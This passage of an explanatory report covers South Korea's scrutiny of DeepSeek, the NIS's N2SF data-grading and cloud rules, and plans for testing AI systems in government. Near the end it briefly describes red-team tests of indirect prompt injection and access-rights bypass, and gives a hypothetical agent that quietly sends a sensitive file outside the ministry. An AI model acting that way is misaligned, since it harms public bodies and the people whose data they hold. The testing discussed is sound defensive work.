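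The first claim was that DeepSeek collects keyboard input patterns, the rhythm of a person's typing, which can help identify someone. The NIS presented this as something the app does. But DeepSeek's privacy policy already listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms", as Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them* had pointed out in January. The NIS could therefore have made the claim without testing anything. DeepSeek removed the item from its policy on 14 February. It later told the PIPC that it had written the clause before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data in any country. The PIPC criticized the clause but did not report finding any such collection. The NIS said that other generative AI services do not collect these patterns, and ChatGPT's privacy policy did not list them.

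The claim about volceapplog.com held up best. The NIS said that the app communicated with this address and others belonging to Chinese companies, so chat records could reach them. This looks like the result of a real test, because anyone who monitors an app's network traffic can see which servers it contacts. The PIPC named a company instead of a web address: Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance. It also went further than the NIS by establishing that DeepSeek sent this company the text of users' prompts and information about their devices.

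DeepSeek replied that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations, and that it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The PIPC answered that this did not require sending Volcano users' prompts. Most reports say DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March. Other chatbots also send data abroad. Nam Seok, who headed the PIPC's investigation division, gave ChatGPT as an example and said DeepSeek differed because it had neither told users nor asked for their consent.

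The NIS was also mostly right that DeepSeek trained its models on what users typed and gave them no way to refuse. Testing an app can reveal that a setting is missing, but not what the company does with text on its servers. The PIPC confirmed that DeepSeek used prompts for training and had lacked an opt-out setting, which it added on 17 March. The PIPC did not say whether DeepSeek used every input, as the NIS had claimed. Training on users' text is common among AI companies, but the PIPC found that DeepSeek's competitors let users opt out.

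The evidence is weaker for the claim that DeepSeek shares user data with advertisers without limit. National Technology News' *South Korean intelligence agency warns of security risks in China's DeepSeek* reports that the NIS based this claim on DeepSeek's terms of service, which may permit sharing that never happens. Press accounts of the PIPC's April findings do not list sharing with advertisers among the violations. DeepSeek assured the commission that the data Volcano processed would not be used for marketing. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time.

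No one disputed that DeepSeek stored user data in China, because it disclosed this in its privacy policy both before and after the February revision. The NIS added that the Chinese government could obtain the data on request under Chinese law. The NIS was interpreting the law, not reporting that the government had obtained data this way, and the PIPC's published findings do not include any such request. ChatGPT also stores South Koreans' data abroad, mainly in the United States, where courts and agencies can demand it. The objection to DeepSeek therefore depends on which government one trusts with the data, a political judgment that an intelligence agency is entitled to make but that testing an app cannot settle.

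On 6 February, after the first South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing would never ask anyone to collect or store data illegally. On 17 February it urged countries not to "overstretch the concept of security" or politicize trade and technology. Asked about the PIPC's findings in April, it said it was not familiar with the "specific situation", according to SpaceDaily, and repeated its denial. The denial does not really address the NIS's worry about requests that are legal in China.

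The NIS also said that DeepSeek answered the same question differently in different languages. When asked in Korean where kimchi comes from, it called kimchi a food steeped in Korean culture and history, but when asked in Chinese, it said kimchi came from China and not Korea. Reuters got the same result when it asked the question. According to the NIS, ChatGPT and CloverX, a chatbot from the South Korean company Naver, did not change their answers in this way. The PIPC's case was about privacy and did not cover this issue. One question about kimchi is a weak basis for comparing chatbots, since language models in general learn different things from text in different languages. Officials who use a chatbot to prepare for talks with China should still know that its answers may depend on the language of the question.

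### The app and the downloadable model

*South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* (Kim, 2025) described the NIS statement as a warning against the DeepSeek-R1 model, but nearly all of the findings were about DeepSeek's app and online service. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1 and run it on their own servers. The user's text then does not go to DeepSeek, so the claims about keyboard patterns, volceapplog.com, training, advertisers and storage in China no longer apply. If another company hosts the model, the text goes to that company, and its terms apply.

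The kimchi problem, by contrast, comes from the model itself. Cross-Border Data Forum's *DeepSeek*, a summary of work by the law professor Théodore Christakis, notes that running the model locally ends the flow of data to China but leaves other weaknesses, including safety rules that users can easily get around and a tendency to repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A downloaded model can also contain a backdoor, although the NIS did not claim to have found one in R1.

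Blocking the app on office computers doesn't fix these weaknesses, and a ministry that wants to use the model has to test it, as the NIS later began to do with open models. R1 would be a bad choice for a briefing on Taiwan. For the bus subsidy report, however, running R1 on a ministry's own work network could in principle be safer than using ChatGPT on its internet-connected network, because the draft would stay on the work network.

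## Opening government networks to AI and testing the systems, 2025 to 2026

Few public bodies could afford to run a model on their own servers, so network separation determined whether most officials could use AI at their desks. The rule caused the same problem for ordinary cloud software. Demand for AI had already outgrown the rule. In August 2025 the NIS told about 800 security officials that more than 60 percent of major public bodies had adopted AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's spy agency convenes AI security officials from public institutions* (2025). The figure probably includes chatbots on internet-connected networks and older kinds of AI, so it does not mean that most officials had an assistant for their work files.

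The NIS first presented its security framework, N2SF, in September 2024 at its Cyber Summit Korea conference. It published a draft guideline in January 2025 and version 1.0 in September 2025. On 1 May 2026 the framework entered the National Cybersecurity Basic Guidelines, which made it long-term official policy. Under N2SF, public bodies keep strong network separation around important data and loosen it around the rest, as 박 (2026), in *[긴급 공공 보안진단]〈하〉AI 활용 넓히고 보안은 강화…N2SF 전환 속도내야*, explains.

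### The three grades

Version 1.0 defines the grades by what the law says about the information and what harm disclosure would do. 박 (2026), in *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대*, gives the definitions:

- **Classified (C):** information that is secret or non-public under the law.
- **Sensitive (S):** information whose disclosure could harm the body's work or the interests of a person or company.
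- **Open (O):** everything else.

A public body that adopts N2SF follows five steps: it reviews its work, data and systems; grades them; identifies the threats to the new arrangement; chooses controls against those threats; and checks whether the controls are adequate and adjusts them. A KISA official told Son that the body has to grade its own C and S data and submit the material to the NIS.

The policy used to consist entirely of separation, but the controls now fall into six groups: permissions, authentication, separation and isolation, control of data flows, protection of the data itself, and management of devices and other assets.

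The guideline also has model arrangements for common situations, including the use of generative AI from a work computer. The computer may hold sensitive files, but the outside chatbot is only fit for open data, so the controls matter most where text leaves the work network. They have to restrict who may connect and to which service, and stop S and C data from going out with the question.

### The bus subsidy report under N2SF

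The 2023 rules barred the official with the report on bus subsidies from pasting it into ChatGPT because it was unpublished. Under N2SF, the official's ministry instead has to consider what would happen if the report leaked.

If the document contained only passenger numbers and a summary of the current law, a leak would hurt nobody, so the ministry could grade it O even before publication. The official could then send it to an outside AI service from the work computer, provided the ministry had set up the connection and approved the service.

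If the report also states the highest subsidy the ministry would accept for each route, it would be graded S, because bus companies could use that figure in negotiations. It should then be used only with an internal AI service or a cloud service cleared for sensitive data. Material on bus subsidies is unlikely to be graded C, but an annex on moving troops by bus in wartime might be. The official would then need a system with no internet connection, or would have to write the summary by hand.

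All this depends on the ministry having adopted N2SF. In a ministry that has not, the official is still bound by the 2023 rule.

### Cautious grading

Telling S from O is hard because almost any internal document "could" harm someone's interests, and 박 reports complaints that public bodies lack detailed examples and criteria. Different bodies have graded similar data differently, and many grade it too high because they fear being blamed for a security incident. This is sensible for the individual official, since grading the bus report S is only somewhat inconvenient, while an official who grades it O could lose a promotion if a newspaper then reports on it.

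How an office classifies its data matters a great deal for AI, because N2SF opens the work network only as far as there is O data to use. Kang Bong-ho, an executive at the security company FasooAI, wrote in a Digital Today column that O data might make up more than 80 percent of the data at bodies that serve the public. Kang's company sells software for N2SF, so the estimate may be too high. Even if it is right, an office that marks everything S will benefit little.

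In response, the NIS planned to send ministries and their affiliated bodies a draft classification guide by the end of 2026. The guide's main model is NIST SP 800-60, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology publication that sorts federal information by type within areas of work such as finance, health and personnel. For each type, it suggests how serious a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be, on a three-level scale. An official classifying a payroll record can look up its type instead of reasoning from a definition. The NIS wants to leave as little as possible to individual discretion and, in particular, to reduce overuse of the C grade.

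The American scheme will not carry over directly, because the C/S/O definitions are about disclosure, while NIST also considers what happens if someone alters the data or makes it unavailable. A bus timetable is O because anyone may read it, but a hacker who changed it could strand thousands of passengers. A lookup table also works better for routine records than for a draft report that mixes several kinds of information. The table's biggest benefit may be that officials who follow the NIS's own guidance are harder to blame for a leak.

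A better table would still not solve the problem that 정 (2026), in *[기고] 공공부문 AI 보안, N2SF 2.0 제정 필요성…AI시대 새로운 안전장치* raises in calling for a second version of N2SF. In the article's example, an official deletes the resident registration numbers and the agency's name from a report and pastes the rest into a generative AI service. The AI can combine the remaining clues to work out what the official removed. For instance, if the bus report refers to "the only operator on the island", the AI can still identify the company after its name is deleted.

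A knowledgeable human reader could often do the same, so the weakness is older than AI. But a model can do it with little effort for thousands of documents, and can draw on details that the official did not notice. Version 1.0 arguably covers the case already, since a report that still identifies a company can harm it and so remains S, but the official believes the redaction has turned it into O. A version 2.0 would be worth having if it required a test of redacted text, for example by having an internal model try to identify the people and companies in it before it leaves the network.

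### Points, money and slow adoption

N2SF is still voluntary, but the government has been trying to encourage adoption. From 2026, state corporations and other public institutions can earn up to 1.5 bonus points in their management evaluations for results from using AI. Son points out that they can hardly earn these points without N2SF, because they cannot otherwise use generative AI on work computers. The NIS also replaced the criterion "implementation of network separation" in its security inspection with "application of N2SF", worth 5.5 points, and added a point for bodies that build it.

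KISA offered 750 million won for each of six adoption projects in 2026, plus 990 million won in contracts for untested arrangements such as wireless work environments. The total, about 5.5 billion won, matches 박's figure for the year's trials. KISA chose the six groups of public bodies and security firms in June, according to SBS Star's *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* (2026). A few institutions, including Korea Western Power and the Korea Water Resources Corporation, had already issued their own tenders.

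The change has no deadline because public bodies differ in their contracts, their budgets and the age of their equipment. Yoon Oh-jun, a former deputy director of the NIS who now advises the law firm Yulchon, told 박 that few bodies were really moving despite two years of major security incidents, and that the government needed to spend more. Experts in the same article wanted one large trial at an important institution, covering everything from data grading to recovery after an attack. That seems right, because a ministry can't learn how to reorganize its network from a trial of a single function, even if the trial shows that a product works.

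### The cloud revision

Grading a report S is useful only if an AI service is allowed to handle it. Many public bodies will want to rent such a service, which makes the NIS's cloud security guideline important. The agency was consulting on a revision to it in September 2026.

The guideline currently grades systems as high, middle or low by importance. The draft would use C/S/O instead, so that a ministry could grade its data the same way for its network and the cloud. The NIS also plans to specify which types of cloud each grade may use.

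The larger change is in what a supplier must build in South Korea. For middle-grade systems, a supplier has had to keep everything physically separate from its private customers' systems, including the control plane, which monitors and runs the cloud. Under the draft, only the systems that create, process or store government data would need physical separation. Software could separate the control plane through access controls, encryption and virtual machines, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독]국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다*. For S and O data, the supplier could also keep its control systems and operating staff abroad if "cybersecurity activities" are guaranteed. 방 does not explain this condition, but it presumably means that the NIS must still be able to inspect systems and investigate attacks.

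This would help global cloud companies, which typically run data centers in many countries with shared tools and would otherwise have to build a separate set for the South Korean government. It may help less with the newest AI models. A model processes the text of every question, so the servers that run it would presumably count as data systems and have to be in South Korea. A company that offers its best model only from American data centers then still could not sell it for S-grade work. For O data, the NIS is considering flexible exemptions from verification for special-purpose services, including generative AI that handles open information. This exemption could matter more to ordinary officials than the rest of the revision.

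Data stored in South Korea can still be controlled from abroad. Depending on how the supplier designs a service, whoever runs its control plane may be able to change permissions or shut it down. American law can also require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. The NIS had objected to DeepSeek partly because the Chinese government could obtain users' data, and the draft allows a milder form of the same risk from friendlier countries.

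The rules on equipment would also loosen. Until now, suppliers have needed products and encryption modules that passed South Korean checks. They could instead use security equipment certified abroad under the Common Criteria, an international standard, and the widely used encryption standard AES. According to 방, the NIS plans to accept such products for public bodies generally, not only in the cloud, from the second half of 2027.

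From the second half of 2027, suppliers would need only the NIS's verification, not KISA's certificate as well. In April, 박 had reported the plan for a single check, which was expected to save companies time and money. Existing certificates would stay valid until they expire. The NIS also promised a review committee of outside experts to make the process more transparent. That transparency is needed because the change removes the only other body involved in approving products.

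최 reports that the trade dispute with the United States helped push the government toward opening the market. The United States has complained for years that the certification rules keep its companies out of the public sector. *문 열린 외산 클라우드, 발 묶인 공공시장* (한, June 2026) reported that the number of foreign infrastructure services registered for public-sector use was already rising rapidly before the revision.

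한 reported on 2 September that South Korean cloud companies, which had built separate facilities to meet the old rules, feared the new ones would make that investment worthless. Five days later, 한 wrote that the companies did not oppose foreign competition itself but wanted no discrimination against those that had followed the existing standards. Honoring their certificates only partly addresses these concerns, because the certificates would keep their value for a few years, but the expensive separate buildings would stop being an advantage as soon as competitors no longer needed them.

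The NIS had hoped to publish the final text as early as September, but it was still collecting opinions late that month. No report of the text's adoption had appeared by early December 2026.

### Testing the systems

Data grades and cloud rules determine which servers a user's question may be sent to, but a model on an approved server can still leak files or follow hidden instructions. The NIS set up the National AI Security Center in February 2025 to deal with such threats. The government added the interagency National AI Security Consultative Group on 28 March. Officials from seven agencies attended its first meeting: the NIS, the PIPC, the presidential committee on digital government, and the ministries for science, foreign affairs, defense and the interior.

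The National Security Office convenes the group when ministries need to coordinate, and the NIS serves as its secretariat, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025). CSIS described a larger role for the NIS, calling it the group's lead coordinating agency. The group can discuss the security risks of an AI technology, but the announcement gave it no power to approve or ban one.

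In the first half of 2026, the NIS prepared for new rules by examining how about 290 public bodies were using AI and managing its security. It also offered to test their systems, and picked 17 of the bodies that asked. Red-teaming at these 17 was still going on in September. 방 gives no results from either exercise. The 17 are unlikely to be typical, since bodies that ask for testing probably take security more seriously than most.

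A red team testing the ministry's bus report assistant might try an indirect prompt injection, or log in as a junior clerk and ask about a personnel file that only managers may open. Testing the model alone, as its developer does, is not enough, because even an assistant built on an excellent model can reveal the file if its search software ignores access rights.

The NIS promised two documents for December 2026. The AI red-teaming guideline is to explain methods and procedures so that public bodies can test their own systems, which they will have to do if the agency can test only 17 at a time. The AI security playbook is to set out the mandatory security measures for AI systems in public bodies. Neither document appeared to have been published by 5 December.

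Until the playbook arrives, it is hard to tell what a public body must do for an AI system beyond following the general rules and passing the security review. Digital Today does not list the measures for such systems in the May 2026 Basic Guidelines. In the meantime, public bodies could consult a red-teaming guide and a manual on AI threats that the science ministry issued in July, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026). The NIS had promised a separate guide to red-teaming, which creates the sort of overlap that CSIS had warned about.

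The NIS plans to open a testbed in 2027 where public bodies and outside security researchers can practice attacks on AI. It plans to introduce a scheme for checking the supply chains of AI systems in 2028. The agency also intends to post its assessments of open models, with advice on countermeasures, on its system for sharing threat information with public bodies. A ministry that is considering whether to use a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 could then look up what the NIS had found in the model itself.

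The NIS also plans to work with the country's AI Safety Institute on a database of threats in cybersecurity, national security, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two would then develop safety evaluations for these areas. The institute had only 14 staff in mid-2025, according to CSIS, so the NIS may do much of the work.

The NIS also wants to extend its safety evaluations from language models to agents, though 방 gives no date. Agents are harder to test because testers have to check what they do as well as what they write. An agent might summarize the bus report perfectly but also send the whole file to an outside translation service. To catch that, testers need a copy of the ministry's systems with fake files and mailboxes, and a record of every action the agent takes. The data grades also have to stay attached to the files. An agent that is allowed to read S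 data and use the internet can send that data outside the ministry unless something checks each transfer as it happens.
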